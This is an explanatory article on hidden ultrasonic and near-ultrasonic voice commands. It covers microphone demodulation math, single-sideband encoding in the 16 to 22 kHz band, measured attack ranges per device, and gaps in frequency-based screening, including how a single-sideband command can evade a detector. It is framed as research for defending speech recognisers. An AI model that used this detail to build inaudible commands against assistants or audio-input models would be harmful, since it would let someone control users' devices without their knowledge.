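# Hidden ultrasonic voice commands and the screening of audio before speech recognition

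## What hidden ultrasonic commands are, and the basics of sound and recording

A hidden ultrasonic command is speech carried by sound too high-pitched for most people to hear. This sound, called the carrier, is a tone with a constant frequency and a strength that varies with the speech signal. Microphones that pick it up convert it back into ordinary speech as a side effect of how they work, and the device then responds as though someone in the room had spoken.

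In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, Xia, Chen and Xu played a web page with a soundtrack inaudible to people in the Chrome browser on an iMac, and a nearby Android phone running Google's voice assistant responded by opening a smart lock. One command in the soundtrack turned the phone's volume down to 1, so that its spoken reply would go unnoticed, and another opened the door. A video can also carry such commands, and the researchers mention YouTube clips, where the signal would sit in a pause in the speech or music. Voice assistants are the usual targets in this literature, but Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, also got near-ultrasonic speech from ordinary loudspeakers into language models that accept spoken input.

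### Frequency, level and who can hear what

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure, and its frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz) or thousands of hertz (kHz). Xia and colleagues put the frequencies of a voice command between 50 Hz and 6 kHz. Ultrasound is sound above 20 kHz, the usual upper limit given for human hearing. Near-ultrasound is the band from about 16 to 22 kHz, which many ordinary loudspeakers can play and few adults can hear. The two ranges overlap slightly, and definitions vary. According to *Development of a Personal Ultrasound Exposimeter for Occupational Health Monitoring*, ultrasound starts at 16 kHz in German practice and often at 17.8 kHz in British practice. *MetaGuardian* (2025), a paper on protecting voice assistants, places inaudible attacks in general at 16 to 40 kHz and calls all of that range ultrasonic. It therefore helps to check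 the carrier frequency before comparing two papers on "ultrasonic" commands.

The level of a sound is a ratio on a logarithmic scale:

$$L = 20\log_{10}\frac{p}{p_0}$$

Here $p$ is the sound pressure and $p_0$ is 20 micropascals, roughly the faintest pressure a healthy young ear can detect at 1 kHz. Each increase of 20 decibels (dB) multiplies the pressure by ten. Levels on this scale are written as dB SPL, for sound pressure level; a soft voice is around 40 dB SPL. Hearing clinics mostly use a different scale, dB HL (hearing level), which sets zero at the normal hearing threshold for each frequency. Ears are much less sensitive at 16 kHz than at 1 kHz, so 25 dB HL is a far stronger sound at 16 kHz, and figures from the two scales can't be compared directly.

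Whether people can hear near-ultrasound depends mainly on their age. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2021) tested 162 adults through headphones and counted how many ears could detect each tone at all (*Extended high-frequency audiometry in healthy adults with different age groups*).

| Age | Ears responding at 16 kHz | At 18 kHz | At 20 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 100% | 78.3% | 52.2% |
| 31–40 | 64.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
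| 41–50 | 38.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 51–60 | 30.8% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 61–70 | 16.1% | 0% | 0% |

The age groups are small (46 to 88 ears each). The researchers also excluded anyone with a history of noise exposure, smoking or drinking, so adults in general probably hear somewhat less than this.

Children hear higher frequencies than adults. In *Audibility threshold for high frequencies in children*, a comparison group aged 7 to 12 had hearing thresholds of 25 dB HL or better at frequencies up to 18 kHz. *Effect of age-related extended high frequency hearing loss on the subjective impressions*, a study of dental-drill noise, included a sound containing only frequencies above 15 kHz. Twenty of 25 teenagers and 16 of 23 young adults heard it, but none of the 14 older adults did.

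Whether someone hears a tone also depends on how loud it is, and the level needed rises steeply at these frequencies. Weichenberger, Bug and colleagues (2022), in *Air-conducted ultrasound below the hearing threshold elicits functional changes*, played tones through a tube into the ears of young adults. The median threshold was 39.3 dB SPL at 14.6 kHz and 106.3 dB SPL at 21.5 kHz, where individual thresholds ranged from 94.3 to 122.3 dB SPL. Those medians come from the 15 people, out of 21 screened, who could hear anything above 20 kHz within the safety limit, so the typical young adult needs a louder tone. Ashihara, Kurakata and colleagues (2006), in *Hearing threshold for pure tones above 20 kHz*, also found that thresholds rose sharply from 14 to 20 kHz and more gently after that, and some of their listeners still heard 24 kHz at 88 dB SPL or more. To rule out that people were hearing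 a lower-frequency by-product of the tone, they also played masking noise below 20 kHz, which changed the thresholds by only a few decibels.

Not all the measurements agree. Ueda, Hanazaki and colleagues (2019), in *Auditory evaluation of very-high-frequency sounds radiated from the Japanese trains part2*, tested four students with a loudspeaker half a metre away. Three of them heard 22 kHz, one at only 42.6 dB. That is about 50 dB below the lowest threshold in the Weichenberger experiment, a factor of more than 300 in pressure. However, the loudspeaker may also have produced lower tones, which the students could have heard instead, and the paper describes no masking noise to cover them. The same doubt applies to an earlier result it reports, in which all eight children tested heard sound up to 22 kHz.

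Sensitivity to very high frequencies varies greatly even among people of the same age. *Public Exposure to Airborne Ultrasound and Very High Frequency Sound* (Leighton, Lineton and colleagues, 2020) cites a gap of 85 dB at 20 kHz between the most sensitive 5% and the least sensitive 5% of people in their twenties. "Inaudible" therefore means "inaudible to these listeners at this level". A near-ultrasonic command that a room of fifty-year-olds cannot hear may be a faint whine or hiss to a teenager.

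### From air pressure to numbers

Most phones and smart speakers use small silicon microphones. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a study of commands sent to commercial voice assistants on ultrasonic carriers, describes how these microphones record sound. Air pressure passes through holes in a fixed plate and bends a thin membrane. The plate and membrane form a capacitor with a nearly constant charge, so the voltage changes when the gap between them changes. An amplifier enlarges this small signal. A low-pass filter then removes frequencies above its cutoff, often 20 kHz, and an analogue-to-digital converter measures the remaining voltage, typically 44,100 times a second. The front end is everything between the air and the speech recogniser, including any later change of sampling rate.

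Ultrasound can carry speech into a recording even though manufacturers rate the microphones for 20 Hz to 20 kHz and the filter is there to remove the rest. The signal passes through the membrane and the amplifier before it reaches the filter, and neither responds in exact proportion to its input. This nonlinearity creates new frequencies, among them the baseband, which is the speech at its ordinary frequencies, and the filter lets these through. The filter should remove a carrier at 25 kHz, but one at 18 kHz is below the cutoff and can survive into the recording.

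Whether it stays there depends on the sampling rate. A digital recording can represent frequencies only up to half the rate at which the converter takes its measurements, because a wave needs more than two measurements per cycle to pin it down. This ceiling is the Nyquist limit:

$$f_N = \frac{f_s}{2}$$

where $f_s$ is the sampling rate. At 44.1 kHz sampling the limit is 22.05 kHz, and the recording has room for the whole band from 18 to 22 kHz. At 16 kHz sampling, a common rate for speech recognition, the limit is 8 kHz. A file at that rate cannot contain an 18 kHz tone as an 18 kHz tone. Either a filter removed it on the way, or it reappeared as a false lower frequency, an error that engineers call aliasing. In neither case will a search for energy at 18 kHz find anything.

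One phone can produce both sorts of file. Google's compatibility rules for Android phones require raw capture at 8, 11.025, 16, 44.1 and 48 kHz, according to Android's *5.4. Audio Recording*. Microphones and loudspeakers also differ between phones. Android's *7.8. Audio* lets a manufacturer declare near-ultrasound support only if the microphone's average response between 18.5 and 20 kHz is no more than 15 dB below its response at 2 kHz. For loudspeakers the limit is 40 dB, a hundredfold drop in pressure. A phone without the declaration doesn't have to meet either limit, so someone designing a check cannot assume that a weak high band in a recording means the high band was weak in the room.

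### The FFT, the spectrogram and the speech recogniser

A recording is a long list of voltages, and frequencies are hard to see in it. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) is an algorithm that calculates how much energy a short piece of audio has at each frequency. For a piece of $N$ samples, it gives results at frequencies called bins, spaced $f_s/N$ apart from zero up to the Nyquist limit. With 1,024 samples at 44.1 kHz, the piece lasts about 23 milliseconds and the bins are 43 Hz apart, so roughly 93 of them fall between 18 and 22 kHz. A longer piece gives more closely spaced bins but blurs the timing of short events.

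A spectrogram places the results of repeated FFTs along a recording side by side, with time running from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and brightness or colour showing energy. Speech appears as shifting bands near the bottom, and a steady tone appears as a horizontal line. Leighton and colleagues describe a teacher near Seattle whose pupils, aged 14 to 18, complained that a high-pitched sound in the classroom gave them headaches. The adults heard nothing. She made a recording, and its spectrogram showed an unbroken line just above 18 kHz. Two maintenance men then used an app on their phones to trace the tone to a faulty motion sensor for the lights, which should have been working at 40 kHz. A frequency check on incoming audio automates this kind of inspection, although a line at 18 kHz need not be an attack.

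A speech recogniser cuts a recording into brief overlapping pieces, computes a spectrum for each, and usually reduces that spectrum to a small set of numbers describing its broad shape. A trained model, nowadays a neural network, then works out which words most plausibly produced the sequence. Voice assistants add an earlier stage that listens only for a wake word such as "Alexa". Neither stage needs much bandwidth. Xia and colleagues played wake words at rising sampling rates until each assistant responded. Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana needed 8 kHz, which preserves speech up to 4 kHz, and Siri needed 12 kHz. The recogniser therefore has no use for energy at 18 kHz, and a developer who wants smaller files has good reason to discard it.

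### Three inputs that go by one name

The phrase "ultrasonic command" can mean speech on a carrier above 20 kHz, speech on a near-ultrasonic carrier, or a digital file in which software has shifted the speech into the 18–22 kHz range. These require different kinds of attacker and leave different traces in the audio that arrives for transcription.

Sending speech on an ultrasonic carrier requires a transmitter near the target. Ordinary playback equipment with a 44.1 kHz sampling rate cannot reproduce sound above about 22 kHz, so the attacker needs a loudspeaker built for ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who hides one near a desk or carries it past the victim. This attacker knows the model of the target device and may have studied another device of the same model, but cannot touch the target, install software on it or get its owner to press anything. Zhang and colleagues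 avoided frequencies from 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear them.

An attacker who uses a near-ultrasonic carrier can be anywhere, because the victim's own loudspeaker transmits the command. Xia and colleagues use frequencies between 16 and 22 kHz and assume that the attacker can get a sound file played through an app, a web page or a video on a social platform. The loudspeaker and microphone may belong to the same phone or to two devices in one room, as with the iMac and the Android phone. Xia and colleagues also assume that nobody is using the target device at the time and that, if the assistant checks whose voice speaks the wake word, the attacker has a sample of the owner's voice. They knew of no assistant that checked the voice again for the command that follows.

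The shifted file produces no sound until somebody plays it. The attacker, or more often a tester, uploads it to a service that accepts audio. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for probing generative AI systems, includes a component that makes such files. Its documentation, Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_converter.AudioFrequencyConverter*, gives a default shift of 20,000 Hz, and a companion guide, Microsoft's *3. Audio Converters*, presents the output as a way to probe models that take audio. A 44.1 kHz file has only 2.05 kHz between 20 kHz and its Nyquist limit, less than half of what Siri needed to recognise its wake word.

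Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, call an attack "logical" if the attacker alters the audio in software and "physical" if the audio is played over the air. They regard logical attacks as a limited real-world threat because the alteration would be lost when the audio is played over the air. That is reasonable for a smart speaker, but much less so for a transcription service that takes uploads, because attackers can reach it only through software.

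The screening program also receives different audio in each case. In an uploaded shifted file, the speech is still at 18 to 22 kHz and the ordinary speech band is nearly empty. No microphone has shifted the words down to where a recogniser could use them, and a proper conversion to 16 kHz sampling will delete them. In a microphone recording of either carrier attack, the words are already in the speech band, and the high band holds a remnant of the carrier or nothing. A check that flags every shifted file can detect energy at the top of the spectrum, but its performance on microphone recordings needs a separate test.

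## How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

A microphone recovers speech from an ultrasonic carrier because its response is slightly nonlinear, and the effect can be explained with school trigonometry.

### Where the squared term comes from

As a rough approximation, Zhang and colleagues treat a microphone as a device that adds a little of the square of the sound to the sound itself:

$$s_{\text{out}}(t) = A\,s(t) + B\,s^2(t)$$

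Here $s(t)$ is the incoming sound, $A$ is the ordinary gain, and $B$, usually much smaller, sets the size of the error. The $A$ term reproduces the sound at a different strength. The $B$ term multiplies the sound by itself, which produces new waves at the sums and differences of the frequencies in it. The differences matter most because two frequencies can both be far too high to hear and still be only 1 kHz apart.

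A complete description would also include the cube, fourth power and higher powers of the input signal. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2018) omits them because they are typically very weak. Even a stronger cubic term would add little to the recovered speech, because cubing a modulated carrier produces frequencies around the carrier frequency and around three times that frequency, well away from most of the speech band.

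The square has a physical cause, at least in part. Most phone microphones have a single fixed plate, and the capacitance between this plate and the membrane depends on the inverse of the gap. A movement towards the plate therefore changes the capacitance more than an equal movement away from it. Honzík and Novak (2024), in *Reduction of Nonlinear Distortion in Condenser Microphones Using a Simple Post-Processing Technique*, derive an output voltage proportional to

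$$y - y^2 + y^3 - \cdots$$

where $y$ is the membrane's displacement as a fraction of the gap. ($B$ is negative in this version. That turns the recovered waveform upside down, which makes no difference to its spectrum.) If a carrier moves the membrane by 1% of the gap, the formula gives a recovered tone with at most 1% of the carrier's strength, or 40 dB below it.

To test the formula, Honzík and Novak placed a small silicon (MEMS) microphone about a millimetre from a reference microphone and played a very pure 1 kHz tone to both. A squared term should add a 2 kHz tone of predictable strength. The measured 2 kHz tone matched the prediction up to about 120 dB SPL, above which the output clipped, probably in the microphone's electronics. The test used no ultrasound, so it supports the form of the formula but does not measure $B$ at 25 kHz.

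Roy and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, make a common simplification when they describe acoustic components as linear in the audible range and nonlinear in the ultrasonic bands. This microphone also distorted an audible tone at 1 kHz. Microphones distort ordinary speech too, but nobody notices because the distortion is much fainter than the original sound. With an ultrasonic carrier, the filter removes the original and leaves only the distortion.

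The error is proportional to the square of the sound pressure, so halving the pressure cuts the recovered speech to a quarter, and lowering the transmitted sound by 10 dB lowers the recovered speech by 20 dB. Roy and colleagues point out that at low levels the speech disappears into the microphone's noise. Zhang and colleagues used much louder sound, 125 dB SPL at 10 centimetres from their loudspeaker. Honzík and Novak's microphone was already clipping at that level, although at 1 kHz rather than an ultrasonic frequency, so the square law may be inaccurate for the loudest experiments.

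### A 1 kHz tone on a 25 kHz carrier

Suppose the "speech" is a single tone at $f_m = 1$ kHz and the carrier is at $f_c = 25$ kHz. The transmitter makes the carrier's strength rise and fall with the tone:

$$s(t) = \bigl[1+\cos(2\pi f_m t)\bigr]\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference plus half the cosine of the sum. Multiplying out the bracket therefore gives

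$$s(t) = \cos(2\pi f_c t) + \tfrac12\cos\bigl(2\pi(f_c-f_m)t\bigr) + \tfrac12\cos\bigl(2\pi(f_c+f_m)t\bigr)$$

The sound in the air has components at 24, 25 and 26 kHz, but none at 1 kHz. The components at 24 and 26 kHz are the sidebands, and a signal with both uses double-sideband modulation. When speech replaces the 1 kHz tone, each sideband widens into a copy of the whole speech spectrum, and the lower copy has its frequencies in reverse order.

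The microphone now squares this signal. Since $\cos^2 a = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos 2a$,

$$s^2(t) = \tfrac12\bigl[1+\cos(2\pi f_m t)\bigr]^2 + \tfrac12\bigl[1+\cos(2\pi f_m t)\bigr]^2\cos(4\pi f_c t)$$

Everything in the second half lies around 50 kHz. The carrier has dropped out of the first half, which expands to

$$\tfrac34 + \cos(2\pi f_m t) + \tfrac14\cos(4\pi f_m t)$$

This is the sum of a constant, the 1 kHz tone, and a 2 kHz tone with a quarter of the 1 kHz tone's amplitude (12 dB less). The low-pass filter then receives the following mixture.

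| Frequency | Strength | Which term produces it | What a 20 kHz filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant voltage) | ¾ $B$ | squared | passes it, but a capacitor blocks it |
| 1 kHz | $B$ | squared | passes it |
| 2 kHz | ¼ $B$ | squared | passes it |
| 24 and 26 kHz | ½ $A$ each | direct | removes them |
| 25 kHz | $A$ | direct | removes it |
| 48 to 52 kHz | up to ¾ $B$ | squared | removes them |

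Subtracting the frequencies in the air from one another gives the same answer. The 24 and 25 kHz tones differ by 1 kHz, as do the 25 and 26 kHz tones, so two contributions add up at 1 kHz. The outer pair, 24 and 26 kHz, is weaker and produces the 2 kHz tone. Shallower modulation reduces the unwanted 2 kHz tone faster than the wanted 1 kHz tone. If the carrier's strength swings by half as much, the 1 kHz tone halves and the 2 kHz tone falls to a quarter.

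Zhang and colleagues leave the 2 kHz component out of their list of new frequencies, although it follows from their equations. The corresponding formula in the 2018 paper by Roy and colleagues includes it.

The filter can't remove the 1 kHz tone because it comes after the nonlinear parts. By the time the signal reaches the filter, the tone is an ordinary voltage at 1 kHz, a frequency the filter has to let through. If the same filter came before the nonlinear parts, it would remove 24, 25 and 26 kHz before they could mix. A steeper filter in the usual place would remove more of the carrier but leave the recovered tone as strong as before. The same is true of any software filter, which acts later still.

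In practice the cutoff varies. In *BackDoor*, Roy, Hassanieh and Choudhury (2017) put it at 24 kHz for microphones that sample at 48 kHz. The lower sideband in this example would then be right at the cutoff, and some of it might reach the recording.

### From a tone to a spoken command

Speech is a mixture of many tones that changes from moment to moment. If $v(t)$ stands for the speech waveform, the same algebra gives the part of the output that lies at low frequencies:

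$$s_{\text{low}}(t) = \frac{B}{2}\bigl[1 + 2v(t) + v^2(t)\bigr]$$

The middle term is the command, and the last is distortion at twice each speech frequency and at the sum and difference of each pair. For example, speech tones at 500 and 700 Hz produce distortion at 200, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 Hz.

The assistant could still decode the words despite the distortion from the squared term. Roy and colleagues (2018) compared the spectrum of that term with the spectrum of the speech for the command "Alexa, mute yourself". Most of the distortion lay underneath the speech frequencies and was weaker than the speech. Some of it fell below 50 Hz, where the original voice has almost no energy, and a detector may be able to use that.

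The term $2v(t)$ exists only because the transmitter sends the carrier along with the sidebands. Without the carrier, the air in the worked example would contain only 24 and 26 kHz, which differ by 2 kHz, so the tone would be recovered at twice its proper frequency. Roy and colleagues derive this doubling in *BackDoor*. For this reason, Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (which shares its title with another paper), add the carrier back after modulation. A double-sideband command in the air should therefore show a steady line at the carrier frequency, with speech-shaped bands on either side.

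The simplest demonstration of the effect uses two steady tones. In *BackDoor*, the tones are at 40 and 50 kHz, and the microphone records their difference, 10 kHz. Song and Mittal give the example of 25 and 30 kHz, which produce 5 kHz. Two steady tones cannot convey a sentence, because their difference is a single fixed pitch, but they make the source of the recorded sound easy to identify.

### What happens in real microphones

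Earlier work had established this nonlinearity only for amplifiers, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether microphones have it too. They put a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier and played it through an ultrasonic loudspeaker to a MEMS microphone and an electret microphone taken from a headphone. The electret microphone is an older design that also works by changes in capacitance. The loudspeaker's signal contained the 20 kHz carrier and sidebands at 18 and 22 kHz. The output of both microphones contained a 2 kHz tone as well, although the electret microphone picked up the whole signal more weakly.

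The MEMS microphone came on a module with a preamplifier, and the researchers took the signal from before that preamplifier to test the microphone alone. Their result conflicts with *MetaGuardian*, which places the mixing in the amplifier, and with Xia and colleagues, who call the amplifier the nonlinear component. It doesn't quite settle where the mixing happens, because a MEMS microphone has electronics inside its own package. The membrane and the amplifier probably both contribute, in proportions that differ between devices. The distinction is of little use for screening recordings, since both parts come before the filter.

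A more serious doubt is that the loudspeaker, which is also nonlinear, may demodulate the signal itself and send audible speech into the room, where any microphone would record it in the normal way. Roy and colleagues met this problem in their 2018 experiments, where five volunteers walked to marked positions in a building and rated how loud the leaking sound was. A 2 kHz tone in a recording is therefore weak evidence that the microphone demodulated the ultrasound, unless someone has checked that the tone was not already in the air.

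In the *BackDoor* experiments, Roy and colleagues tapped a microphone circuit ahead of its low-pass filter and found a clear 60 kHz tone when they played one, so the membrane does move at frequencies far above its rated range. When they played two ultrasonic tones, the difference tone was well above the noise at the same point in the circuit, and every other strong component lay above the filter's cutoff. Third-order products barely rose out of the noise, which supports ignoring terms beyond the square. They then played 45 and 50 kHz tones to phones, a smartwatch, a laptop, a camera and hearing aids, and all of them recorded a 5 kHz tone. They also played 100 of their sounds to seven people, who heard none of them. Seven is a small panel, but 5 kHz is near the frequencies where hearing is most sensitive, so leakage strong enough to explain the recordings should have been easy to hear.

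Zhang and colleagues next tested the word "Hey", generated by a text-to-speech program. They recorded it twice on a Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge, once as another phone played it aloud and once as the ultrasonic loudspeaker played it on a 25 kHz carrier. They compared each recording with the original using mel-cepstral distortion, which measures the difference between two sounds in the compact description of the spectrum that many speech recognisers use. A score of zero would mean no difference. Ordinary playback scored 3.1 and the demodulated version scored 7.6, both below the limit of about 8 that the researchers cite for speech a recogniser can accept.

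The demodulated word barely passed, and this was one word on one phone. A hidden command reaches the recogniser in much worse condition than the same words played aloud, and the score is useful mainly for measuring that damage. Running a recogniser is a better way to test whether it accepts the command. When Zhang and colleagues did that, commands got through on nearly all the devices they tried.

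One of Zhang and colleagues' measurements doesn't fit the square law. They sent a 400 Hz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet and found further tones at 800 Hz, 1,200 Hz and above in the recording. With carriers below 23 kHz, the tones at 800 and 1,200 Hz were stronger than the one at 400 Hz. Under the square law, the 800 Hz tone could be at most a quarter as strong as the 400 Hz tone, and this signal could not produce a tone at 1,200 Hz. A fourth-power term could produce one, as could a second nonlinear stage acting on speech that an earlier stage had already recovered. Zhang and colleagues suspect the audio circuits. The square law predicts which frequencies to look for first, but their relative strengths have to be measured on the actual device.

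### Carriers below 20 kHz

Zhang and colleagues thought that carriers below 20 kHz would not work. They argued that with a carrier just under 20 kHz, the filter would let the carrier and the lower sideband through, the recovered voice would differ from the original, and the recogniser would not understand it. They wanted the entire lower sideband above 20 kHz, which for speech with a bandwidth of 6 kHz means a carrier above 26 kHz.

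Some of their own results were already evidence against this. In a test with an Apple Watch, they used speech limited to 3 kHz and carriers from 20 to 24 kHz. A 20 kHz carrier puts the lower sideband at 17 to 20 kHz, which a 20 kHz filter largely passes, yet the watch still recognized the command 80% of the time. At 21 kHz it recognized the command every time. The researchers could hear a noise like crickets at both settings, so the attack was no longer silent, but the noise did not prevent recognition. The attack failed at 22 kHz, worked at 23 and failed again at 24, which they attributed to the uneven response of the phone loudspeaker. None of these carriers was below 20 kHz, however, so the test did not settle their main claim.

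Xia and colleagues used a carrier at 16 kHz. The squared term produces speech below about 6 kHz, along with distortion. It also produces a second group of frequencies starting at 32 kHz, which the filter removes. The direct term remains between 16 and 22 kHz, but the recogniser ignores it because that range lies outside the speech frequencies. Most of the phones, computers and smart speakers the team tested carried out the commands. Ling and colleagues have since used an iPhone 14 Pro, a metre from an ordinary loudspeaker, to recover speech from signals between 17 and 22 kHz.

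A recogniser that uses only the lower part of the spectrum receives nearly the same input with or without a strong tone at 16 kHz. The earlier objection was mistaken because it was based on the recording as a whole. The tone does make the recording differ from the original speech, and a person with good hearing might find it unpleasant. The objection is partly valid if a device reduces the sampling rate without filtering properly, because aliasing would then move the leftover carrier and sideband down among the speech frequencies.

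A frequency check benefits when the direct term survives, because that term is usually much stronger than the recovered speech. An attacker who moves below 20 kHz to use ordinary loudspeakers leaves the transmitted signal in the recording, at least until a step in the pipeline removes it.

### Fitting speech between 16 and 22 kHz

Ordinary loudspeakers leave the attacker little bandwidth. Between 16 kHz, which Xia and colleagues take as the lowest frequency that people will not notice, and the 22 kHz ceiling of ordinary playback, there is 6 kHz of room. (The lower figure is optimistic, since young adults can hear 16 kHz, so the attack also depends on keeping the level low.)

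Siri needed speech up to 6 kHz to respond to its wake word, and double-sideband modulation takes up twice the bandwidth of the speech, or 12 kHz here. If the upper sideband is at 16 to 22 kHz, the lower one is at 10 to 16 kHz, where most people would hear it. An appendix to the same paper uses 8 kHz of speech per sideband, for a total of 16 kHz, which would be even harder to keep out of the audible range.

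The two sidebands contain the same information, however, one the mirror image of the other. Single-sideband modulation sends the carrier with only one of them, so the signal needs 6 kHz instead of 12 and just fits. For the upper sideband, Xia and colleagues write

$$s(t) = \bigl[1+v(t)\bigr]\cos(2\pi f_c t) - \hat v(t)\sin(2\pi f_c t)$$

where $\hat v(t)$ is the Hilbert transform of the speech, a version with the same frequencies at the same strengths but with each one shifted by a quarter of a cycle. This shift makes the lower sideband cancel.

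For a 1 kHz tone on a 16 kHz carrier, the formula reduces to two steady tones at 16 and 17 kHz. *BackDoor* demonstrated the same effect with two tones at higher frequencies. One sideband is enough because the microphone can produce the 1 kHz tone from the carrier and a second tone 1 kHz above or below it.

For speech in general, squaring $s(t)$ produces a $\cos^2$ term, a $\sin^2$ term and a product of the two. The first two each contribute half their strength at low frequencies, and the product lies entirely around twice the carrier frequency. After the filter has removed the high frequencies and a capacitor has blocked the constant, the squared term leaves

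$$s_b(t) = \tfrac12\bigl[v^2(t) + 2v(t) + \hat v^2(t)\bigr] = v(t) + \tfrac12\bigl[v^2(t)+\hat v^2(t)\bigr]$$

with $B$ set to 1. The command $v(t)$ comes back at the same strength as with two sidebands, but the distortion has a different shape. For a single tone, $v^2 + \hat v^2$ is constant, so the 2 kHz by-product from the 25 kHz example disappears. For two tones, only the difference frequency remains: speech at 500 and 700 Hz leaves 200 Hz, without the extra tones at 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 Hz. A detector built around those higher by-products could therefore miss a single-sideband command.

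The carrier's frequency also affects how much of a command a check on the 18–22 kHz band can detect. In the slides for their paper, Xia and colleagues show one arrangement with the carrier at 16 kHz and the sideband above it, and another with the carrier at 22 kHz and the sideband below it. In the first, the carrier, which is the strongest component, lies 2 kHz below the screened band. The check also misses the speech frequencies up to 2 kHz, which include most of the energy in a voice, because they land between 16 and 18 kHz. Only the part of the command between 2 and 6 kHz appears above 18 kHz. In the second arrangement, the carrier and the lowest 4 kHz of the speech fall inside the screened band, but the carrier is almost at the Nyquist limit of a 44.1 kHz recording, where the recorder's filter may have weakened it.

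## Which devices have been commanded, and from how far

Researchers have sent inaudible commands to most of the phones, watches, computers and smart speakers they have tried, from distances between 1 centimetre and about 9 metres. Much of that variation comes from differences between transmitters. The iPhone 5s responded only within 10 centimetres in one study but from 8 metres away in another. A published range therefore applies to a particular pairing of loudspeaker and target, and a short range does not prove that the target is safe.

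### Ultrasonic loudspeakers at close range

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of the early tests, trying 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems in an office with background noise of about 55 dB SPL. The setup favoured the attacker. The team used a laboratory signal generator, a power amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker that produced 125 dB SPL at 10 centimetres. Each device's microphone faced the loudspeaker, and if a device had several microphones, the team chose the one that recovered the speech best.

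The tests measured the farthest distance at which the wake word alone woke the assistant, and the farthest at which a command worked after somebody had woken the assistant by hand. A command counted only if the assistant recognized every word correctly.

| Device | Assistant | Farthest for a command | Farthest for the wake word |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
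| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| iPad mini 4 | Siri | 92 cm | 51 cm |
| Nexus 7 | Google Now | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p | Cortana | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | S Voice | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| MacBook | Siri | 31 cm | not applicable |
| iPhone SE | Siri | 30 cm | 25 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Honor 7 | HiVoice | 13 cm | 14 cm |
| Audi Q3 | built-in system | 10 cm | not applicable |
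| iPhone 5s | Siri | 7.5 cm | 10 cm |
| Nexus 5X | Google Now | 6 cm | 11 cm |
| iPhone 6s | Siri | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | failed | 2 cm |

Half of the device models responded to a command only at 30 centimetres or less, or not at all. Only three responded from more than a metre. All six iPhone models ran Siri, but their results cover the whole range from failure to 175 centimetres, so the microphone and its circuits matter more than the assistant. The recogniser makes some difference too. On the iPhone SE, voice search in Chrome worked at up to 16 centimetres and Siri at up to 30. Two phones of the same model can also differ, as a second iPhone SE with slightly newer software responded at up to 21 centimetres.

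The ranking is less exact than it looks because the devices did not all receive the same command. The phones had to transcribe a ten-digit telephone number without a mistake, while the Echo only had to recognize "Open the back door".

Sound level explains the distances fairly well. With the loudspeaker 10 centimetres away, the Apple Watch transcribed every command correctly above 106 dB SPL, and the Galaxy S6 Edge needed 114 dB. In open air, the level drops by about 6 dB whenever the distance doubles. A level of 125 dB at 10 centimetres therefore falls to 114 dB at about 36 centimetres and to 106 dB at about 87. The limits in the table are 36 centimetres for the Galaxy and 111 for the watch, so this calculation matches the phone's limit and somewhat underestimates the watch's.

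Zhang and colleagues also tried portable equipment. In the Apple Watch test described earlier, a Galaxy phone's own loudspeaker worked from 2 centimetres away, with audible leakage at 20 and 21 kHz. Adding an external amplifier and an ultrasonic transducer extended the range to 27 centimetres, which is enough for someone walking past a desk but not for someone across the room.

These figures are out of date. The phones ran software from 2016 and 2017, and Google Now, S Voice and Cortana have since disappeared as voice assistants. The carriers that worked ranged from 20 to 42 kHz, depending on the device, and this range still matters for a frequency check. Most of it lies above the Nyquist limit of an ordinary 44.1 kHz recording.

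### Why one phone resisted

The iPhone 6 Plus stood out because it woke only at 2 centimetres and never carried out a hidden command. Zhang and colleagues cited it as an example of a microphone that resists the attack well. Xia and colleagues' near-ultrasonic commands also failed on it. To find out why, they played an 18 kHz tone to this phone and to an iPhone X, raising the level from 60 to 130 dB, and measured the voltage in the recordings. The iPhone X's output stopped rising in proportion to the sound at 73 dB, while the iPhone 6 Plus's output stayed proportional until 115 dB.

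They concluded that the older phone has a low-gain amplifier, which stays well away from the range where it distorts. Automatic gain control could also bend such a curve, so the test doesn't fully isolate the amplifier. Either way, the phone's resistance came with poor recognition of ordinary speech, which few manufacturers would accept. When the team played a spoken command at the level of a soft voice from 50 centimetres, the iPhone 6 Plus woke 10% of the time and never carried the command out. The iPhone X and XR did both every time.

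### Across a room

Distance weakens a hidden command faster than a spoken one. Each time the distance doubles, a voice loses about 6 dB, while a hidden command loses about 12 dB because of the square law. Air also absorbs ultrasound more strongly than speech. An attacker can turn up the power, but a single loudspeaker then leaks audible speech.

In 2017, Song and Mittal reported that their attack had high success rates against an Android phone and an Amazon Echo at 2 to 3 metres. According to Roy and colleagues, the attack gained its range by becoming partly audible.

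Roy and colleagues avoided this trade-off in 2018 by dividing the command among many small ultrasonic loudspeakers, so that each leaked only a faint fragment of sound. Their array had 61 loudspeakers and a 6-watt power limit. In their worst-case analysis, its total leakage stayed 5 to 10 dB below the threshold of hearing. The team sent 984 commands to an Amazon Echo and 200 to smartphones, in a laboratory and an open corridor, with recorded household and office noises playing.

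On average, half of the wake words worked at 24 feet (7.3 metres). The longest distances were 27 feet (8.2 metres) for Siri on an iPhone 5s and 30 feet (9.1 metres) for S Voice on a Samsung S6. Complete commands had a slightly shorter range, because the recogniser had to get every word right.

Zhang and colleagues had woken the same model of iPhone from at most 10 centimetres. The new transmitter increased that range about eightyfold, so the phone's position near the bottom of the earlier table was weak evidence that it was safe.

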